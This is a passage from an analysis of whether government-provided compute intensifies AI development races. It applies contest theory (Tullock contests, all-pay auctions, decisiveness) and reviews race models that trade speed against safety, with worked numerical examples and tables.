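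This result depends on the raffle's assumption that the first unit of compute counts as much as any other. In frontier AI, a developer with a thousandth of the compute has far less than a thousandth of the chance of winning. Suppose a newcomer needs 5 units before anything counts. At a price of 1.5, those units cost 7.5, but the profit from entering, before paying for them, is only about 2, so the newcomer stays out. If the government supplies exactly those 5 units, the newcomer enters and buys another 8.2 with its own money. An allotment below the minimum would not affect the race if the newcomer still couldn't afford the rest, but one that just covers the minimum could draw in additional private spending.

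Entry may also strengthen the incentive to commit early. Dixit finds that when there are many contestants, each will overcommit if none of its rivals has a better than even chance of winning. In the example, no contestant has a better than even chance after the newcomer arrives.

### Prizes, subsidies and head starts

A government that wants more effort from developers could also add to the reward for winning. In *Incentivizing R&D*, Fu, Lu and Lu (2012) study a sponsor, such as the US Department of Defense, that divides a budget between a prize and subsidies that make the competing firms more efficient. They find that prizes and subsidies reinforce each other, and that the harder the innovation, the more of the budget should go to subsidies. Depending on conditions, the sponsor should favour the underdog or back the favourite as a "national champion". Their sponsor wants the best winning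 product, which depends more on the front-runner's work than on total effort.

*Marginal Subsidies in Tullock Contests* (Thomas and Wang, 2017) compares how a larger prize and subsidies for either side affect total effort. Subsidising the weak side works better when the contest is decisive enough, and subsidising the strong side does when it is random enough. At $r=1$, a small budget should go only to the weak side, and a large one to both.

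The unequal race from the discount model shows how much the method of subsidy matters. The leader pays 1 per unit of compute and the laggard pays 4. The government has 22.2 to spend, which is what it would cost to halve the laggard's price. It pays the laggard's price of 4 for any unit it gives away.

| How the government spends 22.2 | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
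| Nothing spent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Free units for the laggard | 18.0 | 5.6 | 23.6 |
| A larger prize | 19.6 | 4.9 | 24.4 |
| A discount for the leader | 24.1 | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| A discount for the laggard | 22.2 | 11.1 | 33.3 |

Free units come last because 4 of the 5.6 replace the laggard's own purchases. The discount comes first because the laggard has to buy compute to benefit from it. Someone who wants to help the laggard while disturbing the race as little as possible would reverse this order and prefer the free units. The ranking would change if the government could obtain compute much more cheaply than the laggard can.

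An allotment of free compute can act as a discount on further spending. Thomas and Wang cite a 1990 study by Lichtenberg of American military contractors. The subsidy for each extra dollar these contractors spent on research seemed to be zero in the short term, but it was substantial in the long run because of the Pentagon's rules on which costs it would allow. Developers that expect a bigger allotment next year if they do more this year have a similar reason to spend.

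#### Head starts in a winner-take-all race

Free compute gives its recipient a head start, and the effect of a head start depends heavily on decisiveness, or how reliably the most effort wins. The all-pay auction is the opposite extreme from the raffle, because the contestant who makes the most effort always wins. Contestants vary their effort unpredictably, so economists work with averages. When the leader pays 1 per unit and the laggard pays 4, the leader uses 12.5 units on average and the laggard 3.1.

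If the laggard gets 4 free units, they have no effect in the raffle. In the all-pay auction, the leader has to beat those 4 units before any of its own effort counts, so its average purchase rises to 16.5 units, while the laggard still buys 3.1. The free units don't crowd out any purchases. Each one adds two units to the race, itself and one more from the leader, until the head start is so large that the leader no longer expects to gain from competing.

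*Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (2016) generalises the comparison. In an all-pay auction, an organiser who wants more effort does better with head starts than by multiplying a contestant's effort, but in a raffle the reverse is true. A free allotment of compute works like a head start, and a discount works like the multiplier. So the less luck matters in AI, the less a government can count on a free allotment to keep the race calmer than a discount would.

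Kirkegaard (2012), in *Favoritism in asymmetric contests*, finds that when contestants don't know each other's strength, a head start for the weak contestant raises total effort, while handicapping the strong one by a fixed percentage may or may not raise it. Siegel (2014), in *Asymmetric Contests with Head Starts and Nonmonotonic Costs*, also counts incumbency, past investment and better technology as head starts, which leading AI developers already have. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a version of Siegel's model with one prize worth the same to everybody. In that version, contestants whose head starts rank third or lower add no effort, and a leader adds none if its head start exceeds the runner-up's by the full value of the prize. Free compute for a developer in distant third place would then not affect competition between the leaders unless it moved that developer into the top two.

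There is a little field evidence on whether people ease off when given a head start. A Brazilian public university added 30 points to the admission scores of applicants from state schools. Chowdhury and colleagues report that more of these applicants got in, but their test performance didn't improve significantly, while applicants from private schools did marginally better. University admissions differ from AI competition, but this is the pattern we would expect when a bonus doesn't change the reward for further effort and rivals feel some pressure.

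### Can anyone race with free compute?

All of these results assume that a free unit can help its user win. If academics use national research resources for work that never feeds into a frontier model, their allotments add nothing to racing effort. Ten free units for a university laboratory would then leave 50 units of racing at 50, so they are not equivalent to ten for a newcomer.

A company given public compute may race harder even if it is barred from using that compute in the race. For example, a laggard might be able to afford 10 units and need 6 of them to serve its customers, leaving 4 for the race. The government gives it 6 more units on condition that it uses them only for customers. The laggard complies but moves its own 6 units into capability work, and now races with 10. The leader responds by going from 16 to 21.6, and total effort rises from 20 to 31.6. The condition would keep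 the grant from adding to the race only if the recipient wasn't already paying for the permitted work, or could already afford all the racing compute it wanted.

Free units may also be less useful than bought ones, because the chips are older or the user has to wait in a queue. If a free unit does half the work of a bought one, a well-funded developer with 10 free units cuts its purchases by 5 instead of 10. The race is no more intense, but the two developers together use 60 units of hardware to do the work of 50 bought ones.

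## Whether lower decisiveness offsets greater equality

The discount and allotment examples mostly kept decisiveness at $r=1$. A lower $r$ could cancel the extra effort that equality causes, but only if sharing compute lowers $r$ enough.

### Does sharing compute make a lead count for less?

Equal compute and low decisiveness both produce even odds, but when compute is equal, the gain from buying more still depends on decisiveness. If two developers have 25 units each, buying a 26th raises a developer's chance of winning by about half a percentage point at $r=0.5$, 1 point at $r=1$ and 2 points at $r=2$.

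The main argument that sharing lowers decisiveness is that luck matters more to who wins once everyone has similar machines. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, speaking to Knowledge at Wharton, called this general idea the "paradox of skill": where both skill and luck affect results, luck matters more as skill improves. *Luck versus Skill in Investing* (Advisor Perspectives, 2012) includes his example of the men's Olympic marathon, where the gap between the winner and the runner in 20th place shrank from 40 minutes in 1932 to 9 minutes in 2008. When runners are that close, one can miss a medal because of a blister or a badly timed drink.

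This argument supports the claim that luck decides more races, but it gives runners little reason to train less. In 1932 the average gap between consecutive finishers in the top 20 was about two minutes, so running a minute faster would have gained a runner about half a place on average. By 2008 the gap was about 28 seconds, and the same minute would have gained about two places. When rivals are closer, luck matters more, but extra effort also gains more. The second effect is the usual reason to expect a race to intensify when competitors become more equal.

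To see what would lower $r$, it helps to know where the formula comes from. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, review a derivation in which each contestant's performance is its effort multiplied by a random amount of luck, and the better performance wins. They add that effort can itself be the product of several inputs. For AI, suppose that performance depends on compute $x$ multiplied by $t$, the developer's efficiency in using it. The odds are then

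$$\frac{p_1}{p_2}=\left(\frac{t_1x_1}{t_2x_2}\right)^{am}$$

where $a$ is how strongly performance responds to compute and $m$ is higher when luck varies less. Decisiveness is the product of the two, $r=am$. Giving both developers the same $x$ changes neither $a$ nor $m$, so sharing compute lowers $r$ only if something else happens along with it.

Public compute could lower $a$ through diminishing returns, if it moves everyone to a larger scale where extra compute achieves less. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) offers some support for this. It relates the training compute of 809 language models to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Among the smaller half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute roughly tripled the odds of a correct answer, after an adjustment for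 guessing. Among the larger half, it raised the odds by about 60 percent. But each half contains only 61 models, and test scores are an imperfect guide to market success. The effect of compute also didn't change significantly over the period studied, even though the compute used to train the top model grew about 5,000-fold.

Public compute could also come with rules that spread its results. Gan works out the extreme case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so research no longer affects who wins the prize ($r=0$). Gan notes that real releases come late and that labs keep some research private, so part of the contest would return. In this case the publication rule, rather than the compute, lowers $r$, and a government could impose such a rule without sharing any compute.

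The opposing argument is that when compute is equal, small differences in talent or algorithms decide the race. Mertens and colleagues also give the best evidence for this. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute. But they also find that, mainly with smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of a unit of compute as others, and equal access to compute would not change that.

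The gap between frontier rivals is probably much smaller. The coefficients in the same study imply that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were about 6 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, roughly a twofold spread among the four, with wide margins of error. Doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling compute. With equal compute, a developer twice as efficient as its rival would have a 67 percent chance of winning at $r=1$ and 80 percent at $r=2$.

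Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation is probably luck, since no company would choose to train an inefficient model, but some reflects choices such as specialising a model for a particular task. The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, which also use a lot of compute while answering, so the figures may not describe current models well.

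Sharing compute could even raise $r$. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how a shortage of compute pushes some labs towards risky "moonshots", new algorithms that would save a lot of compute if they worked. Labs with enormous training runs may prefer proven methods because they lose more if a run fails. A laggard given plenty of compute might become cautious too, which would reduce the role of luck in who wins. Epoch AI adds that most of the labs' compute spending goes on experiments, including tests of whether new algorithms still work at larger scale. Part of a lab's apparent advantage in talent is therefore an advantage in compute, which sharing would reduce.

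If talent decided more of the outcome, developers would have a reason to shift spending from chips to people. Pay already ranges from about 50,000 dollars a year for a postdoctoral researcher to more than 30 million for a few stars, according to Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers*. Epoch AI calls the idea that the stars are simply far better the "naive explanation", so the pay gap is weak evidence that talent is decisive. But if developers competed more on salaries and less on chips, the race would look calmer on any measure that counts only compute.

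On balance, there is no good reason to expect equal compute alone to lower $r$. Diminishing returns might lower it somewhat, and a strict duty to publish could lower it a lot.

### Why nobody has measured it

No estimate of $r$ exists for AI, so researchers who model AI races choose or infer a substitute. Gan assumes that labs devote 50 percent of their compute to capability research, and from this he infers how sensitive a lab's odds against a rival are to months of head start, rather than to relative compute. In his model, arriving a year early multiplies those odds by 2.5. If he halves the sensitivity, the labs devote only 8 percent of their compute to capability research, and if he doubles it they devote 95 percent, the most his model allows.

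*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. It sets the uncertainty in the race at 0.1 in one case and 0.2 in another, without estimating either value. The higher setting gives the countries more room to pause rationally, as we would expect if lower decisiveness calms a race.

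Measuring decisiveness is hard even in sport, where the results are public. Jia and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't observe effort, so they use a stand-in, such as money spent, which introduces error. Results also affect later effort. In a study of basketball, Jia dropped games in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because teams with a safe lead often rest their best players, and games near the end of the season, when some teams had nothing left to play for.

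These problems are worse for AI. A successful model brings in revenue that pays for more compute, so causation between effort and winning runs both ways. There are only a few frontier developers, they release a few important models a year, and nobody has agreed on what would count as winning the race. Jia and colleagues also point out that if one group of contestants has never lost to the others, the results can't show how much stronger it is. Without a measured value of $r$, the practical approach is to calculate how far it would have to fall to offset greater equality, then judge whether that is plausible.

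### How far decisiveness would have to fall

For a general value of $r$, let $k=c_1/c_2$, the leader's price divided by the laggard's. The first-order conditions again lead both developers to spend the same amount of money:

$$c_1x_1=c_2x_2=\frac{rVk^r}{(1+k^r)^2}$$

The laggard's chance of winning is $k^r/(1+k^r)$. Subtracting its spending from its expected winnings gives its profit:

$$\pi_2=\frac{Vk^r(1+k^r-r)}{(1+k^r)^2}$$

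The laggard will compete steadily only if this payoff isn't negative, so the equilibrium exists only when $r\le 1+k^r$. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) gives the same condition. It produces the earlier limits on $r$ of 1.19 for a fourfold price gap and 1.38 for a twofold gap. Above the limit, the laggard would lose money by competing all the time. It can't stay out for good either, because the leader would then cut its effort to almost nothing and the laggard would want to return. Any $r$ up to 1 satisfies the condition, however unequal the prices are.

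In the familiar race for a prize of 100, with $r=1$ and prices of 1 for the leader and 4 for the laggard, the leader uses 16 units and the laggard 4. Suppose a programme lowers the laggard's price to 1 and also changes $r$. With equal prices, $k=1$ and each developer spends $100r/4$, so the leader's effort is $25r$ and total effort is $50r$. The leader's effort falls only if $25r$ is less than 16, which requires $r$ below 0.64. Total effort falls only if $50r$ is less than the original 20, which requires $r$ below 0.4.

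| Prices before levelling | Leader's effort before | Total effort before | Leader calmer if $r$ falls below | Total effort lower if $r$ falls below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 16 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 1 and 2 | 22.2 | 33.3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 1.25 | 24.7 | 44.4 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The closer the rivals are at the start, the less $r$ has to fall to calm them. Close rivals already race nearly as hard as equals, so levelling adds little effort for lower decisiveness to offset. Starting from $r=1$, $r$ must fall below $4k/(1+k)^2$ to reduce the leader's effort or total spending, and below $2k/(1+k)$ to reduce total effort.

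A developer with twice its rival's compute wins 67 percent of the time at $r=1$, 61 percent at $r=0.64$, and 57 percent at $r=0.4$. A moderate weakening of the link between compute and success could therefore keep the leader from speeding up, but total effort wouldn't fall unless doubling one's compute gave very little advantage. Between the thresholds of $r=0.64$ and $r=0.4$, the two measures of racing move in opposite directions. At $r=0.5$, for example, the leader's effort falls from 16 to 12.5 while total effort rises from 20 to 25.

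A smaller discount raises the leader's threshold only slightly. If the programme only halves the laggard's price, from 4 to 2, the leader is calmer if $r$ falls below about 0.68, compared with 0.64 under full equality. The threshold for total effort rises more, from 0.4 to about 0.55, because the laggard buys less than it would at an equal price.

Differences in efficiency change these numbers considerably. Suppose the leader also gets twice as much out of each unit of compute, about the spread among the frontier developers studied by Mertens and colleagues. Before levelling, it is so far ahead that it needs only 9.9 units. Equal prices make the laggard a much greater threat, and $r$ has to fall below about 0.40 to keep the leader at its old level, or 0.25 to reduce total effort. If the laggard is more efficient instead, the leader starts at 22.2 units, and any fall in $r$ leaves it calmer.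 So lower decisiveness is least likely to offset levelling when the leader has both cheaper compute and better algorithms.

All this assumes that developers pay for their compute. Free compute weakens the calming effect, because lower decisiveness reduces only what developers buy. At $r=0.4$ and a price of 1, each developer would buy only 10 units. If a government gives each of them 20, they buy none but together use all 40, twice as much as in the unequal race.

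### When the most compute always wins

Levelling's effects in a random race and a decisive one differ most when the decisive race is an all-pay auction. Suppose again that the leader pays 1 per unit and the laggard pays 4. The laggard will never use more than 25 units, because 25 already cost it the entire prize of 100. The leader could therefore be sure of winning by using slightly more than 25 units, and would profit by about 75.

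The leader picks an amount at random between 0 and this ceiling of 25 units, so its effort averages 12.5 units. The laggard stays out three-quarters of the time and otherwise picks from the same range, so its effort averages 3.1 units. Expected total effort is about 15.6 units, less than the 20 units in the raffle.

If the laggard's price falls to 1, the laggard can use up to 100 units before the cost exceeds the prize, and the leader has to be ready to match that. Each now picks an amount between 0 and 100, averaging 50. Expected total effort rises from about 15.6 to 100, and on average the two developers together spend as much as the prize is worth.

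The table shows the effect of levelling at other values of $r$, with $r$ held fixed. The last row covers every $r$ of 2 or more because, according to Sahm, all such contests have the same expected efforts as the all-pay auction.

| $r$ | Leader's effort, prices 1 and 4 | Leader's effort, both prices 1 | Total effort, prices 1 and 4 | Total effort, both prices 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 25 |
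| 1 | 16 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 1.19 | 16.1 | 29.8 | 20.1 | 59.6 |
| 2 or more | 12.5 | 50 | 15.6 | 100 |

Equalizing access intensifies the race most when decisiveness is high, because that is where inequality restrained it most. In the all-pay auction, a laggard with expensive compute poses little threat, so the leader needs only enough compute to beat what its rival can afford. At $r=0.5$, a laggard with a quarter of the leader's compute still wins a third of the time. Because the leader already faces a serious rival, making the two equal raises its effort by only an eighth.

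A policymaker who doesn't know $r$ therefore can't say whether fully equalising prices would raise the leader's effort slightly or quadruple it. If the race starts out as one that the most compute always wins, $r$ would have to fall from 2 or more to below 0.5 for the leader's effort to be lower after prices become equal, and to below about 0.31 for total effort to be lower.

### When lower decisiveness makes a race more intense

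A fall in $r$, which the calculations so far treat as calming, can increase total effort when rivals are unequal. For equal rivals, lowering $r$ always reduces effort, except that changes above 2 make no difference. Sahm shows that for unequal rivals, total effort first rises with $r$ and then falls. At prices of 1 and 4, it peaks at about 20.2 when $r$ is 1.11, then declines to 15.6 at $r=2$. Raising $r$ makes each unit of compute count for more, but it also makes it harder for the laggard to win, and beyond the peak the second effect is stronger.

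*The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests* (Wang, 2010) finds that the best value of $r$ for an organiser falls as the difference in contestants' abilities grows. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Morgan, Tumlinson and Várdy, 2018) finds a similar pattern in large contests with many prizes. More accurate ranking intensifies competition between contestants of similar ability, but when abilities differ enough, it discourages the weak and makes the strong complacent.

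A government could therefore intensify an unequal race by making compute less decisive without making it more equal. If it leaves prices at 1 and 4 but imposes a publication rule that lowers $r$ from 2 to 1.11, the laggard has a reasonable chance and always competes, the leader responds, and total effort rises by 29 percent. Total effort would fall below its starting level only if the rule pushed $r$ below about 0.59. If both developers paid 1, the same rule would cut total effort from 100 to about 56.

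## Models of AI races in which speed competes with safety

The contests described so far include only capability work, so they can show how hard developers race but not how dangerous the race is. More effort does not necessarily mean more danger. Suppose a developer uses 16 units of compute for capability work and 4 for safety work, and a discount lets it use 28 for capability and 12 for safety. Its capability effort rises by 75 percent, and the share it gives to safety rises from 20 to 30 percent. Disaster becomes more likely only if 12 units of safety work protect a system built with 28 units less well than 4 units protected one built with 16. That could happen, since a more capable system may be much harder to make safe.

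When AI developers have rivals, the compute and time they spend on safety could have gone into winning. Five models of AI races are built around that trade-off. Their results differ on whether closer rivals make a race more dangerous, mostly because of assumptions that are easy to identify.

### A thin lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each starts with a capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the winner's safety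 level alone.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if another team succeeds. The enmity $e$ is how much a team minds losing. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses safety level $s$, the runner-up can overtake it only by dropping to just below $s-\Delta$. The runner-up would then win and get about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it gets $(1-e)s$. Overtaking pays whenever $es$ is greater than $\Delta$, so the leader has to lower its own safety until overtaking no longer pays:

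$$s_{\text{top}}=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

If the lead is larger than the enmity $e$, the leader can be completely safe. When $e$ is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent, and disaster is certain if the teams are exactly equal.

This model provides about as strong a case against levelling as any model could, even though no competitor in it works harder. The leader's effort is fixed, and the danger comes entirely from the precautions it gives up when a rival gets close.

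Adding teams has a similar effect, because the average gap between the best two is $\mu/(n+1)$ with $n$ teams. For $\mu=1$ and an enmity of 0.5, the formula in *Racing to the Precipice* gives an average chance of disaster of 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. At an enmity of 1, the figures are 67 and 83 percent. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and if capability matters enough, a larger field makes a weak team less likely to win.

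The effect of public compute on risk depends a good deal on how it changes capability. If a free allotment adds the same amount to every team's capability, the lead stays the same and so does the risk. But if capability grows with the logarithm of compute, equal allotments shrink the lead. If one developer buys 90 units and another buys 10, giving each 20 more would cut the lead by about 41 percent, provided neither changed its purchases.

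Lower enmity makes every version of the race safer or leaves it unchanged, and a government could try to lower it without changing how much compute anyone has. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, since the winner keeps less. In the paper's formula, if developers pledge half the prize and regard a donation as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 0.8 falls to an effective 0.5. A leader ahead by 0.2 then raises its safety level from 0.25 to 0.4. A government could make such a pledge a condition of receiving public compute, but the developer most likely to win might need that compute least.

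The result is this harsh only because the model assumes that the higher score always wins. A runner-up can therefore be sure of winning by giving up just enough safety to overtake the leader, so a tiny lead doesn't protect the leader.

### When a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, relax that assumption. Two states have capabilities and choose safety levels as before, but the one with the higher score only has a better chance of winning:

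$$P_1=\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}$$

Here $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety level, and $e$ is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, so enmity is now written $\eta$. Decisiveness is now $m$ instead of $r$, but their values aren't comparable because this formula uses the difference between the two scores, not their ratio. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 62 percent of the time at $m=5$, 73 percent at $m=10$ and 88 percent at $m=20$. As $m$ grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues found.

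With a finite $m$, equality no longer makes disaster certain. When two equal states know each other's capability, the first-order condition gives each a safety level of $2/(m\eta)$, up to the maximum of 1. Solving the same equations for an unequal pair shows how closeness and decisiveness together affect the chance of disaster, which the table gives at an enmity of 0.9.

| Decisiveness | Leader ahead by 0.3 | Equal states |
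|---|---|---|
| $m=10$ | 68% | 78% |
| $m=5$ | 50% | 56% |

Making the states equal raises the risk in both rows. But if a programme that made them equal also cut $m$ from 10 to 5, the risk would fall from 68 to 56 percent. If $m$ fell only to about 6.9, the risk would stay at 68 percent. Lower decisiveness could therefore offset the effect of greater equality on the risk, which is the measure that people worried about AI care about most. But equal compute alone gives no more reason to expect a lower $m$ than a lower $r$.

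In the first row, the leader's safety level falls from 0.38 to 0.22 when its lead disappears, while the laggard's rises from 0.18 to 0.22. The race is still safer overall when one side leads, even though the laggard takes more risks, because the laggard wins less often and the leader is much more careful.

#### What rivals learn about each other

In the paper's model, when states discover each other's capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger in less decisive races and the second in very decisive ones. In the main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. A public programme that announced how much compute each developer received might therefore calm a less decisive race but intensify a very decisive one.

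Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. The United States had neglected its satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The launch showed that the two countries were closely matched, and the US put its own satellite into orbit four months later. With long-range missiles, secrecy led American officials to think they were far behind, so they built quickly, though by 1961 they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model rather than test it. Both fit the model, but they mainly show states speeding up and contain little evidence about safety.

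The paper also considers races in which the loser contributes to the danger, as it would if both sides ran risky tests during the race. The more the loser's safety level counts, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and so takes less care. Wider access to compute might have this effect if it let more developers run experiments that could go badly wrong.

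The model takes capability as given. The two states divide fixed budgets between performance and safety, so the model leaves out the extra purchases they would make if compute were cheaper.

### The laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, makes the best case that catching up can lower the danger. It models a race between two states, each with a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level, and it can either wait or deploy any version of the technology up to the limit of its knowledge. A more powerful version is more likely to win. But the closer a state goes to the limit of its knowledge, the more likely it is to cause a disaster, which is worse for both sides than losing. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the technology without risk.

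In one worked example, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries an 11 percent risk of disaster, and deploying one level below that limit carries a 1 percent risk. If the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1, the laggard takes the 11 percent risk by deploying now. If it first catches up to level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful system at a 1 percent risk.

What the laggard does depends on how much it minds losing and on how good its inferior technology is:

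- If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the inferior technology has little chance of winning, the laggard waits. Catching up gives it something worth deploying, so the shared risk rises.
- If the rivals are bitter enemies and the inferior technology has a fair chance, the laggard gambles. Catching up lets it compete less recklessly, so the shared risk falls.

Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is neck and neck with a rival has a fair chance of winning honestly, and one who is hopelessly behind gives up, but one in between can win only by cutting the corner.

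This contradicts the simple formula $\Delta/e$ for two reasons. Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, whereas here a state can wait, and the knowledge it gains by waiting makes a given level of performance safer. A state that has caught up also has a reasonable chance of reaching level 3 first, so it has something to lose by rushing.

So it matters whether compute counts as knowledge. A note in the draft suggests that hardware, data and skilled engineers may affect the race in a similar way. That seems only partly true of hardware. A developer can use compute to run tests that show how a system fails, which is the kind of knowledge the model describes, or just to make a poorly understood system more powerful. In the model, the second use would leave the laggard at level 1 with a better chance of winning from there, and a hostile laggard that had been waiting might start to gamble.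 The same grant of compute could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how the laggard used it.

#### When safer technology invites more risk

The draft of *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a technology safer reduces the harm from each use but tempts states to use versions they would otherwise have avoided. The paper calls this risk compensation.

In an example with an enmity of 0.3, the two states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if doing so carries a risk below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy only a less powerful version. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, making a disaster more likely overall. Further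 safety improvements would then make a disaster less likely, because the states would already be acting as recklessly as they could.

This danger is smaller between bitter rivals, because they are more likely to be using the riskiest versions already. In practice it is hard to know which case applies. The draft also assumes that when there is more than one equilibrium, rivals will settle on the one with the lowest risk, so these figures describe the safest of the possible outcomes.

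### When developers buy compute for both purposes

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, come closest to the question of public compute, because their developers buy it at a price that a government could change. Each developer $i$ buys $X_p$ units for capability work, which they call performance, and $X_s$ for safety work. The results are

$$p_i=B_iX_{p,i}^{\beta_i}\qquad\qquad s_i=A_iX_{s,i}^{\alpha_i}p_i^{-\theta_i}$$

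where $p$ is performance and $s$ is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. At $s=9$ it is safe nine times out of ten. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ how quickly the results grow with compute. The most important letter is $\theta$, which sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If $\theta$ is high, a powerful system needs far more safety work than a weak one. If it is negative, better systems are easier to make safe.

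A developer's chance of winning, $q_i$, is its share of total performance. That makes the contest a version of the earlier one, with $\beta$ in the place of $r$. Its expected payoff, for a prize of 1, is

$$u_i=\sigma q_i-(1-\sigma)d_i-c(X_{s,i}+X_{p,i})$$

where $\sigma$ is the probability that nobody causes a disaster, $d$ is what a disaster costs the developer, and $c$ is the price of compute. In the main version any developer can cause a disaster. In another, only the winner can.

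#### The price of compute for everyone

When developers are identical, dearer compute makes them safer if and only if

$$\theta>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If a developer doubles both its safety work and its performance work, the extra safety work multiplies the odds of safety by $2^{\alpha}$ and the extra performance divides them by $2^{\theta\beta}$. When $\theta\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, increasing both in proportion makes the developer less safe, so a higher price for compute improves safety by making every developer do less of both. When $\alpha$ is larger, cheaper compute improves safety.

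A numerical example shows that effort on capability can rise without changing the danger. With the prize scaled up to 100, suppose each of two developers loses 50 in a disaster, the price is 1, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, so that the threshold for $\theta$ is 1. Suppose also that the productivity constants make each developer 90 percent safe. At $\theta=1$, each then buys about 6.1 units for capability and 4.1 for safety, and the chance of avoiding disaster is 81 percent. If the price halves, both developers double all their purchases, and the chance of avoiding disaster is still 81 percent.

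Starting from the same 81 percent, halving the price would lower the chance of avoiding disaster to about 80 percent if $\theta$ were 1.5 and raise it to about 83 percent if $\theta$ were 0.5. These changes are small for a doubling of compute, but the constants are invented, and other values could make the changes larger.

Nobody knows the true value of $\theta$. Jensen and colleagues think a strong trade-off is probably more likely. They also cite a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness in language models improve at similar rates as the models grow, which would put $\alpha$ close to $\beta$ and the threshold close to 1. That evidence is thin, since harmlessness in a chatbot isn't the same as keeping a much more capable system under control.

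#### A discount for one developer

The condition on $\theta$ concerns a price that all developers pay. A discount for only one developer also changes the competition between developers. If one developer is twice as productive at capability work as the other, and the government can halve the price for either, which developer should get the discount?

When any developer can cause a disaster and $\theta$ is low, the government does better to subsidise the less productive developer. Both developers are fairly willing to invest in safety, and helping the leader would widen the gap and push the laggard to cut corners. When $\theta$ is high, the government does better to subsidise the more productive developer. This relieves some of the competitive pressure on the leader, so it can invest more in safety, whereas a subsidised laggard would still have strong reasons to skimp on it. At the highest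 values of $\theta$ in the example, the government does best to subsidise neither.

If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the more productive developer is better whenever $\theta$ is above $-1$, so helping the less productive developer is better only if greater performance makes safety much easier.

In the model, subsidising whichever developer cares more about safety, regardless of productivity, reliably improves safety only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. If the careful developer is careful because a disaster would harm it more, it is often better to subsidise the careless one, which would cut safety much more if it fell behind.

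As a subsidy pushes one developer's compute price towards zero, the probability of avoiding disaster approaches 1, even if a smaller subsidy would have reduced it. The developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it has no need to hurry and can spend its nearly free compute on safety. Brundage favours one project far ahead of all others for the same reason. The safety gain comes from one developer's lead, not from equal access. The result also assumes that the prize has a fixed value. A subsidised developer that wants more powerful AI sooner for its own sake may not use its lead to be careful.

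These results held in numerical solutions of the model for many sets of values, but they could fail for values nobody tried. The model also does not let developers enter or leave the race, so it leaves out some of the most likely effects of a generous programme.

### Compute reserved for safety work

A government might hope to avoid this problem by giving away compute on condition that developers use it only for safety. Jensen and colleagues don't analyse this policy, so what follows is an inference from their equations.

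If the two identical developers who each buy 4.1 units for safety each receive 3 free units that they can use only for safety, each will buy only 1.1 units for safety. The grant replaces purchases, as a general allotment does. Neither developer spends the savings on capability work, because both had already bought as much of that as they wanted, so the chance of disaster stays the same.

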